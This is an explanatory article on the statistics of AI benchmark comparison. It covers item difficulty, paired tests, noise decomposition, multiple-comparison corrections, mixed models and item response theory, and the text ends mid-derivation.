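# Adjusting AI Benchmark Scores for Item Difficulty

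## How item difficulty enters a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. An evaluator runs a model on the set, marks each answer, and reports the average as the model's score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. The score depends on both how good the model is and how hard the questions are, and a reader can't separate the two effects from the average alone.

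Evaluators call each question or task an item. The results of several models fit in a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If evaluators run a model several times on an item, the cell holds the share of runs it passed. The average of a row is the model's score. Item difficulty is how likely a stated group of models or people is to fail the item, and its simplest measure is the average of a column, which is the share of models that passed. The group must be stated because an item that every model fails one year may be easy for the next year's models.

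Most published evaluations keep only the row averages of the matrix. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues against this practice. Its public archive holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score as an average over difficulty. Let $s(z)$ be a model's expected result on items of difficulty $z$. If a benchmark has $n$ items with difficulties $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, the model's score on it is

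$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i).$$

The curve $s$ depends on the model, while the benchmark's creators determine the difficulties by choosing the items. These difficulties are often unevenly spread. Sun and colleagues found that in 10 of 25 popular benchmarks, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be spread evenly from easiest to hardest.

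### Two models, two sets of items

Suppose model A solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. One evaluator tests A on 80 easy and 20 hard items, and A passes 76 + 6 = 82 of the 100. Another tests B on 50 easy and 50 hard items, and B passes 45 + 20 = 65. A leads by 17 points, but only because its items were easier. On B's 50/50 set, A would score 47.5 + 15 = 62.5%, which is 2.5 points behind B.

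| | Easy items | Hard items | Score on 80 easy, 20 hard | Score on 50 easy, 50 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |

Even when both models take the same items, the winner depends on the mix of easy and hard items. A does better on easy items and B on hard ones, so A wins by 2 points on the 80/20 set and B wins by 2.5 points on the 50/50 set. They tie when two thirds of the items are easy.

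### The parts of a result

Statisticians separate these influences by splitting each result into parts. The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Write $y_{mir}$ for the result of model $m$ on item $i$ in run $r$. Then

$$y_{mir} = \mu + a_m + d_i + g_{mi} + e_{mir}.$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is the average result across all models, items and runs. The model effect $a_m$ is how far model $m$'s own average lies above or below $\mu$. The difficulty main effect $d_i$ is the amount by which item $i$ raises or lowers every model's result alike, so it is positive for an easy item and negative for a hard one. The model-by-item interaction $g_{mi}$ is the remaining effect that recurs whenever model $m$ attempts item $i$, for example because the model can use the one software library that a coding task needs.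 The last term, $e_{mir}$, is chance variation between runs. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next.

With a single run per item, researchers cannot distinguish the interaction from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore uses three runs of everything. It also adds further terms for the AI judge that marks the answers.

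Difficulty tends to be the largest of these parts by a wide margin. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a model of this kind to 29,923 attempts by 54 AI models at 1,117 tasks. The tasks came from nine agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through many steps. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, the standard deviation was 2.41 between tasks in the same benchmark, 0.78 between models, and 0.88 for the pairing of model and task. If a typical model passes a task half the time, it would pass a task one standard deviation harder about 8% of the time, while a model one standard deviation better would pass the original task about 69% of the time. The models in the data were released close together, and a sample reaching back several years would show a wider spread between models.

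Chance explains less of the variation in results than differences between items do, but it still matters on any one item. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, about three quarters of the variance in single results lay between problems and one quarter between runs of the same problem. The models ran at a low randomness setting, and a higher one would presumably increase the share due to chance. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated every test 30 times and also found that the benchmark, the system, the item and their pairings left about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

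Adding items reduces the effect of chance on an average, but not the effect of a different mix of easy and hard items. With 800 easy and 200 hard items for A, and 500 of each for B, the expected scores are still 82% and 65%.

### When difficulty cancels

Suppose an evaluator averages each model's results with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, where an item the model never saw has weight zero. Leaving chance aside, the difference between two scores is

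$$S_A - S_B = (a_A - a_B) + \sum_i (w_i^A - w_i^B)\,d_i + \sum_i \left(w_i^A g_{Ai} - w_i^B g_{Bi}\right).$$

The difficulty main effects are in the middle term, which is zero if each item has the same weight for both models. Hardy and colleagues likewise state that main effects drop out of a comparison only when the conditions and weights are the same. If one report counts every item equally and another averages by subject first, difficulty affects the comparison even though both models answered identical questions.

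The formula accounts for all of A's lead. With the 50/50 set as the reference, the overall mean is 63.75%, and the model effects are −1.25 points for A and +1.25 for B. An easy item raises either model's expected result by 28.75 points, and a hard item lowers it by the same amount. The interaction adds another 3.75 points for A on easy items and subtracts 3.75 on hard ones, and the signs reverse for B.

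| Part of A's lead over B, in points | A on 80/20, B on 50/50 | Both on 80/20 | Both on 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model effect | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Difficulty main effect | +17.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-by-item interaction | +2.25 | +4.5 | 0 |
| Total | +17 | +2 | −2.5 |

Scoring both models on the same items removes the 17.25 points that came from difficulty alone. The interaction remains, and on the 80/20 set it is large enough to reverse the order of the models. The zero in the last column appears only because the 50/50 set is the reference. With 80/20 as the reference, A would have the higher model effect. Choosing a reference set means choosing a target mix, the proportions of easy and hard items that the evaluation should represent, and data on A and B cannot determine that mix.

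Some interactions are artefacts of measuring in percentages. A constant gap in log-odds is wide in percentage points near 50% and narrow near 0% or 100%, so switching to log-odds removes the interaction. Rescaling can't remove the interaction for A and B, because A leads on easy items and B on hard ones, and any rescaling that keeps results in order leaves the same one ahead at each difficulty.

When a score is judged on its own rather than against another model's, the difficulty of its items doesn't cancel out. Suppose a company will deploy only a model that scores at least 70%. A passes on the 80/20 set and fails on the 50/50 set, regardless of which model is better. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. Hardy and colleagues found that score levels were less reproducible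 than rankings on all nine of their agent benchmarks. On several, the reliability of score levels stayed near zero even as the number of tasks grew.

Scoring two models on different items does not bias the comparison if both sets are drawn at random from the same pool. Difficulty then adds noise, which shrinks as the sets grow, and Miller gives a test for this situation. Using the same items for both models makes the comparison more precise, because models tend to get the same items wrong. The comparison can be biased when the sets differ for reasons other than chance.

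### How models come to face different items

A benchmark can change while keeping its name. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined a revision of the time-horizon suite that METR, an evaluation group, uses to estimate how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Seven systems had results on both versions. If the revision had multiplied every system's result by the same factor, a line through the old and new results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. In this small sample, the revision widened the gaps between systems as well as shifting their level, so subtracting a constant on the logarithmic scale would not undo it.

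Other benchmarks never repeat their questions. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives language models 500 new questions about future events every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that raw scores are not comparable when forecasters answer different questions. Their headline comparison, between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction), is an extreme case. The superforecasters took part in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025. They share no questions, so they can be compared only through other models in between. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection, though the company has an interest in the matter because the superforecasters are its own.

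Adaptive tests deliberately give models different items to save money. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one such procedure to medical questions. The first item is random. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that is expected to sharpen the estimate most. It stops after a set number of items or once the estimate is precise enough. Stronger models therefore get harder items than weaker ones, which pulls their raw percentages together. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) lists these different test paths as a drawback of the method because they complicate direct comparison.

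Developers also choose which results to publish, and *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as common. An average over the published results may therefore favor items that suit the model. Other results are missing because agent evaluations are expensive. In the leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues used, only 9 of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks. Costa found METR time horizons for 26 of 27 closed systems and for none of 35 systems with downloadable weights.

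Finally, evaluators retire a benchmark once models have nearly solved it, so older models have scores on the old benchmark and newer models have scores on its successor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models still score markedly higher. Average scores cannot separate the part of that rise due to ability from the part due to contamination, meaning test questions that ended up in training data.

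### Floor and ceiling effects

A solved benchmark is worth retiring because items that every model passes can't distinguish between models. Items that every model fails can't either. Evaluators call these losses of information ceiling and floor effects, respectively. Suppose someone adds 100 trivial items to the 50/50 set, and A and B pass them all. A's score rises from 62.5% to 81.25% and B's from 65% to 82.5%, so B's lead halves from 2.5 points to 1.25 even though neither model has changed.

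Score gains start to shrink well before an item is fully solved. An improvement of 0.5 in log-odds lifts a model from 50% to about 62%, but it lifts a model at 98% only to about 98.8%, a gain of less than one item on a 100-item test. Gains also shrink near 0%. Hardy and colleagues analyzed SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which every model in their data scored below 10%. They got higher estimates of ranking reliability from log-odds than from an analysis that treated passes and fails as ordinary numbers.

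According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), as models improve, the easy items are the first to stop separating them, so the share of useful items keeps falling and benchmarks need a steady supply of harder ones. This can happen quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, uses items chosen for a target band of scores between 46.9% and 74.6%, based on the models available on 24 August 2026. By 14 October the public board listed 108 models, of which 29 fell inside the band and 22 above it, with the best at 91.6%. The items still separated weak models from middling ones but had become too easy for the top models, whose users are probably the ones most interested in small differences.

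Evaluators have four main ways to handle item difficulty. They can subtract models' scores on the same items, which removes the main effect of difficulty but requires shared items. They can estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale, usually with a logistic model, which lets them compare models that answered different items. They can score each result against a reference performer, such as a human, another model, a chance rule or a market price. Or they can report unadjusted scores separately for each difficulty level, with the number of items in each.

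## Comparing models item by item on the same questions

When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them without knowing how hard any item is. A paired comparison averages the item-by-item differences between the two models' results, which cancels the main effect of item difficulty.

There is a strong case for making no adjustment beyond a paired comparison. Other methods first require something else, such as a difficulty for every item or the performance of a human group, and mistakes there carry over into the comparison. A paired comparison needs neither, and it assumes no particular curve linking difficulty to success. It works for partial credit as well as for passes and fails, and anyone with the two models' rows of the response matrix can redo it in a spreadsheet.

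Item-by-item comparison can also be precise with few items. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models in all 36 possible pairs, with 156 to 160 shared tasks per pair. After a correction for the number of tests, 34 of the 36 gaps were statistically significant. The other two were between models next to each other on the leaderboard. Muse-Spark-1.1 led GPT-5.6-Sol by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 5.1, and GLM-5.2 led Grok-4.5 by 1.9 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.4.

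### The variance of a paired difference

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the two models' results on item $i$, and let $D_i = A_i - B_i$. The estimated gap is the average of $D_i$ over $n$ items. Its standard error, which is the typical size of its error, is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)/n}$. To find $\mathrm{Var}(D)$, write each result as a deviation from its model's average, subtract, square and take the mean. The two squared terms give the variances and the cross term gives the covariance:

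$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive when both models do better than their own averages on the same items. If the models answered separate random sets of items, it would be zero, and the two variances would add.

Shared difficulty makes the covariance positive. Chance variation between runs is independent across models, so it contributes nothing. The covariance comes from the part of each result that depends on the item, which is mostly the difficulty main effect. In the earlier example, on the 50/50 set, model A scores 32.5 points above its average on easy items and 32.5 below it on hard ones, while model B scores 25 points above and 25 below. Even with only two levels of difficulty, the covariance is 0.325 × 0.25 ≈ 0.081, which is a correlation of about 0.35 between the two models' results.

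Suppose a benchmark has 400 items and both models score near 60%. A pass/fail result with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, here 0.24. Without pairing, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(0.24+0.24)/400}$, or about 3.5 points. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5 across items, their covariance is 0.12, and pairing reduces the standard error to $\sqrt{0.24/400}$, or about 2.4 points. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the threshold falls from 6.8 points to 4.8.

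The table below gives one set of results that fits these numbers.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 192 | 60 | 252 |
| A fails | 36 | 112 | 148 |
| Total | 228 | 172 | 400 |

A scores 63% and B scores 57%. The interval for A's lead is −0.8 to 12.8 points when calculated from the two scores alone, which includes zero, and 1.2 to 10.8 points when calculated from the item-level results.

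All the evidence about which model is ahead comes from the 96 items on which they disagree. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired passes and fails, uses only those items. Its statistic is $(60-36)^2/(60+36) = 6.0$, which gives a p-value of about 0.014. Adding 100 trivial items that both models pass would shrink A's lead from 6 points to 4.8 but leave the statistic unchanged. Ceiling effects therefore make a gap look smaller in points without weakening the evidence that it exists.

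A gap can be significant in one set of results even if the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. A benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. With 400 items and a correlation of 0.5, that is nearly 7 points. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 2,100 items with pairing and 4,200 without.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this standard to public leaderboards. Among 40 comparisons between small open models on four benchmarks, 11 fell short. All seven gaps of 2 points or less fell short, and all 23 gaps above 5 points passed. The paired design needed fewer items than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

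Kotawala also found that standard sample-size calculators are easy to misuse. Several base their figure on the variance of one model's results, and a user who multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation gets about half the items needed. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the comparison needs 1,028 items, but this method gives 515.

### Miller's recommendation and clustered items

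The recommendation to compare language models this way comes mainly from Miller, who treats the items in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger pool of possible items. Miller asks developers to publish the difference for each pair of models, its standard error, and the correlation between the two sets of results. With the correlation, readers can compute the paired standard error themselves:

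$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(A,B)}.$$

In an invented example from the paper, a model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The paired interval for Galleon's win runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's wins include zero, so winning two of the three benchmarks doesn't show that Dreadnought is the better model.

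MGSM has 2,500 items, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Items that come in groups like this are called clustered. Reading tests with several questions about one passage have the same structure. A model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of the questions, so the items carry less information than their number suggests. Miller's correction first adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares them:

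$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2}.$$

The correction barely changes the standard error when the deviations within a cluster are uncorrelated, but when they are nearly identical, each cluster counts as roughly one observation. On results from Anthropic models, the correction multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test, by 1.88 on MGSM, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

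Those ratios are for single scores. Pairing should remove part of the problem, because a difficult passage is difficult for both models and its effect drops out of the difference. Clustering still matters when one model has an advantage on particular passages or subjects. Kotawala measured this for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-item exam, using its 14 subjects as clusters. Clustering multiplied the number of items needed by 1.88 for the median pair of adjacently ranked models, and by 31.5 for the fourth and fifth models. Those two were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent items could have detected, but much of it came from specific subjects, so after the correction even the full exam was too small to detect it.

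Whether to apply the correction there depends on the claim being made. If the evaluator cares only about those 14 subjects, the advantage in them is real and needs no correction. If the subjects are a sample of academic knowledge in general, a different selection might have put the fifth model ahead. The decision is simpler for passages in a reading test, where the correction applies because nobody cares about those particular passages.

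### Data noise and prediction noise

A paired difference can be wrong because of the items chosen or because of chance in the models' answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. If $x$ stands for the item and $\varepsilon$ for the chance in one run, the variance of a result splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(A)\big].$$

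The data variance, on the left of the plus sign, measures how much the model's pass rate differs from item to item. The prediction variance, on the right, is the average variance between runs of the same item. The same formula holds with $A - B$ in place of $A$. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but only adding items reduces data noise.

Data noise is irrelevant if an evaluator cares only about the benchmark's exact items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, makes the same distinction. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized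 accuracy. Most claims about a model's ability are about the wider population, and Wang criticizes published evaluations that base their error bars on repeated runs alone.

Wang then measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The total paired variance turned out to be predictable. For most benchmarks,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) \approx \mathrm{E}[A]\,(1 - \mathrm{E}[A]),$$

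which is the variance of a single model's pass/fail results. For two models with similar scores, this is the same as saying that their results correlate at about 0.5, as in the 400-item example. A reader who sees only a published score of 60% on 400 items can therefore estimate the standard error of a gap to a similar model at about 2.4 points.

Wang explains the rule by supposing that two models have the same chance $u$ of passing any given item, and that $u$ varies across items according to a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so on most items the models either nearly always pass or nearly always fail. The chance that one model passes an item and the other fails it is $2u(1-u)$, which averages exactly $p(1-p)$ over the distribution. At a 60% pass rate, the models disagree on 24% of items on average, or 96 out of 400. All of this disagreement is due to chance, since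 the two models are equally good at every item.

Real pairs of models depart from the rule in both directions. Among Kotawala's top ten on MMLU-Pro, correlations between neighboring models ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, so the rule greatly overstates the noise for some closely matched models. Wang notes that on multiple-choice tests, models scoring near chance behave more like independent guessers. Wang's data cover only benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis doesn't correct for clusters.

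#### What repeated runs add

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated runs helps a lot. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, for models that pass about half of its 164 problems.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
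| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about 7 points either way on this benchmark. Two models with error bars that wide must be about 10 points apart for the gap to be significant. Pairing and averaging would lower that threshold to 4 points or less with the same 164 problems.

Averaging more runs helps little once prediction noise is small next to data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. If it were exactly half in the 400-item example, the total standard error would be 2.4 points with one run of each item, 1.5 with five runs, and 1.1 with an unlimited number. A single run on 2,000 items would also give 1.1, with the same number of model calls as five runs on 400 items.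 New items therefore lower the standard error more than repeated runs do for the same number of calls, but writing them takes extra work.

Averaging helps most when the two models are nearly identical. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same version of a model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise. An unpaired analysis did not distinguish the runs. A paired analysis gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each item's results over five successive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

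Without repeated runs, a single odd result can produce a gap in scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test in which one setup of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two setups differed by 0.300 on one of the five tasks. After three runs per setup, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, unless the model will actually run at the lower setting, because this can turn prediction noise into data noise. If a model's chance of answering true/false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, always giving its likelier answer turns each chance into 0 or 1, and the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code,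 fit this account. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

An evaluator who averages is also choosing to measure the average pass rate. Suppose one model solves every item 60% of the time and another 90%. If the user takes the most common of many answers, both will be right nearly every time, because the correct answer is the most common one for both. Wang still recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, but the model with the highest average pass rate isn't always the best one in a system that retries or votes.

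### Why harder items do not make up for small samples

Many recent benchmarks, especially for agents, have few items because each one is expensive to write and run. Their defenders can argue that hard tasks make up for the small number of items. A model might guess its way to a decent score on 100 multiple-choice questions but not through a complex engineering task, so each success should count for more.

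Wang accepts part of this. If a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, nobody would object that the sample size was one. But a single success is that informative only when it was very unlikely beforehand, which means the model will probably fail, and a failure gives almost no information. Once models start solving some of the tasks, success is no longer so unlikely and the ordinary statistics apply. Two equally good models will each solve some tasks the other misses.

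Suppose A solves five tasks that B fails, and B solves none that A fails. Under McNemar's test, if the models were equally good, a split this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%. Meeting the usual 5% standard therefore takes at least six such tasks, even when B solves none that A fails, and this minimum doesn't depend on the tasks' difficulty. On a benchmark of 80 tasks of which each model solves about four, such a result is unlikely even if one model is clearly better.

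Wang points out that interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they look at how the candidate worked. A benchmark usually records only pass or fail from hours of work. Wang concludes that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will probably need to extract more information from each item.

Small samples also make error bars less reliable, because the usual formulas assume that the average of the differences is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that this assumption is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, for both paired comparisons and single scores. In their simulations of single scores with 3 to 100 items, the standard intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. When a model passes every item, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the score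 is certain. Wang is less strict and accepts the normal approximation above 100 items. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, five common paired tests all kept their false-positive rates within about a percentage point of 5%. For pass/fail results on a small benchmark, an exact version of McNemar's test avoids the normal approximation.

### Comparing many models at once

Benchmarks usually compare more than two models, and the number of pairs rises from 6 with four models to 45 with ten. If every pair gets its own test at the 5% level, some gaps will look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared items. In 19% of simulations, at least one of the six tests found a false difference. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, cut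 this to 4%. *APEX-Accounting* used a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every pair, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

Mandujano Reyes analyzes all the models together with a mixed model. This is a regression that estimates a separate average for each AI model and treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a common distribution:

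$$y_{mi} = \mu + a_m + d_i + e_{mi}, \qquad d_i \sim N(0, \sigma_d^2).$$

The formula is the previous section's decomposition of a result, with the interaction and chance combined in $e_{mi}$ because each model has only one run per item. The term $d_i$, called a random effect, captures the effect an item has on every model's result, so it serves the same purpose as pairing. With two models and one run per item, the balanced version of this analysis gives the same answer as a paired t-test. With more than two models, it gives one overall test of whether any of them differ, which the evaluator can run before comparing individual pairs. Adding a second random effect for each passage or subject extends the analysis to clustered items.

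Leaving out the item effect makes comparisons between models less precise. Mandujano Reyes tested the method on six small open models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 MMLU-Pro items. A first version, with a random effect for subject but none for item, gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the gap between two models, about the same as without pairing. Adding the item effect cut it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from direct pairing.

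Pairing helped less here than Wang's rule predicts. The figures imply a correlation between models of somewhat under 0.4, perhaps because the models were guessing on many items. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly both with and without pairing, and three of those five survived the correction for multiple tests. One of the three narrowly missed the cutoff in the mixed model (p = 0.0034 against 0.0033), so two defensible analyses of the same data disagreed about it.

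Mixed models can also include features of the AI models and items. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge, relates accuracy to model size, with random effects for item, language and model family. Models from the same family resemble each other, as do items in the same language, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. A simpler analysis without the item effect gave very similar estimates of the relationships themselves.

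NIST fitted mixed models to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, using a transformed scale suited to passes and fails. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals, because the method makes more assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of item difficulties. NIST says these intervals are better only when the mixed model fits the data. The method also separates variation between runs from variation between items. The tested systems averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Their results varied more between items on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies" but less between runs, so repeated runs would help more on "Formal Fallacies".

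### Limits of pairing

A paired comparison needs item-level results for both models, which developers seldom publish. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources that claimed a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had released item-level results for the tasks in its claim, though the files would take up only a few megabytes. Jarmak points out that nobody can recover the covariance from two averages. Wang's rule is a rough substitute, but it is least reliable for very similar models, where precision matters most.

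Both systems must also face the same problem. Jarmak describes a planned experiment in which one system would have received a modified copy of a code repository and the other the original. The two tasks had the same label, but Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the problems differed, so subtracting the results would not have removed the effect of difficulty. Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least resources. Many neighboring models on leaderboards are separated by less than that.

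Even a perfect paired comparison only measures the gap between two models on one mix of items. If the 80/20 and 50/50 sets from the earlier example had 5,000 items each, the paired intervals would be roughly 0.7 to 3.3 points in A's favor on the first and 1.0 to 4.0 points in B's favor on the second, and both results would be highly significant. Adding more items would narrow each interval but wouldn't make the results agree, because the two sets have different mixes of items.

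The result is also only a difference between two models, so it can't show whether either one clears a fixed threshold, such as the company's 70% in the earlier example. It gives no information about a third model tested on other items.

Wang shows that a single error bar for each model can't, in general, give the right precision for every comparison, because the precision of a gap depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose a 400-item benchmark covers two families of two models each, and all four score near 60%. Within a family the results correlate at 0.9, so the standard error of a gap is 1.1 points. Across families they correlate at 0.45, and the standard error is 2.6 points. Error bars narrow enough to be right within both families would make every gap across families look more than twice as precise as it is, while bars wide enough for those gaps would hide real differences between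 models in the same family. Wang proposes publishing the standard error for every pair instead.

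## Estimating ability and difficulty on one scale

Two models that took different tests have no shared items on which to compare their scores. Specialists in educational testing developed item response theory to deal with the same problem among students who sit different exams. The theory assigns every test-taker an ability and every item a difficulty on the same scale, and predicts each result from the difference between the two.

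### The one-parameter model

The simplest version, the one-parameter model, has a single number for each item. (It is a statistical model, not an AI model.) If an AI model has ability $\theta$ and an item has difficulty $b$, the chance of a pass is

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of passing is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when the model is one unit above the item, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The log-odds of passing are $\theta - b$, so a harder item lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. The formula therefore has a difficulty main effect but no model-by-item interaction. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that Elo ratings in chess follow the same equation in different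 units, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

This is enough to compare two models that have no items in common, as long as a third model has taken items from both of their tests. Suppose the items within each of two sets are equally hard. Model F scores 88% on set 1, and model G scores 73% on set 2. Model H took both sets and scored 73% on set 1 and 50% on set 2. H is one unit above set 1 and level with set 2, so set 2 is one unit harder. F is two units above set 1. G is one unit above set 2, and therefore also two units above set 1. F and G have the same ability, although their scores are 15 points apart.

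Evaluators call this linking, and here it depends entirely on H. If no model had taken both sets, adding 5 to the difficulty of set 2 and to the ability of every model tested on it would not change any predicted score. The results would then be compatible with F being far better than G or far worse. Several sets can be linked in a chain if each shares some models with the next, but errors accumulate along the chain.

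### Fitting the scale

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together from the response matrix. As before, $y_{mi}$ is model $m$'s result on item $i$. The program looks for the values that make the observed results most probable, which means maximizing

$$\log L = \sum_{(m,i)\ \text{observed}} \Big[\, y_{mi} \ln P_{mi} + (1 - y_{mi}) \ln (1 - P_{mi}) \Big].$$

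The fitting procedure starts from rough guesses of ability and difficulty. It then raises the ability of each model that passed more items than predicted, raises the difficulty of each item that more models failed than predicted, and repeats until no change improves the fit. The measure of fit includes only the cells of the matrix that hold a result, so a model is not penalized for items it was never tested on.

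The calculation can fail on large benchmarks. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted a version with slopes to results from 2,211 models on six benchmarks. A standard software package failed to converge for the four benchmarks with the most items. Their algorithm was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative.

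Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference $\theta - b$ unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary and has to be chosen, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0. In the one-parameter model, the curve's fixed steepness sets the unit. If items can have different slopes, the unit must also be chosen, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope gives the same predictions.

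The ratio of two models' abilities therefore doesn't measure how much better one is than the other. In the units that the research organization Epoch AI used for a 2025 paper, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81, so GPT-5's was 46% higher. In the units Epoch AI uses now, the two models have 150 and 130, so GPT-5's is only 15% higher.

### Why complete data give back the raw ranking

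The best-fitting ability for a model satisfies a simple condition. Differentiating $\log L$ with respect to $\theta_m$ and setting the result to zero gives

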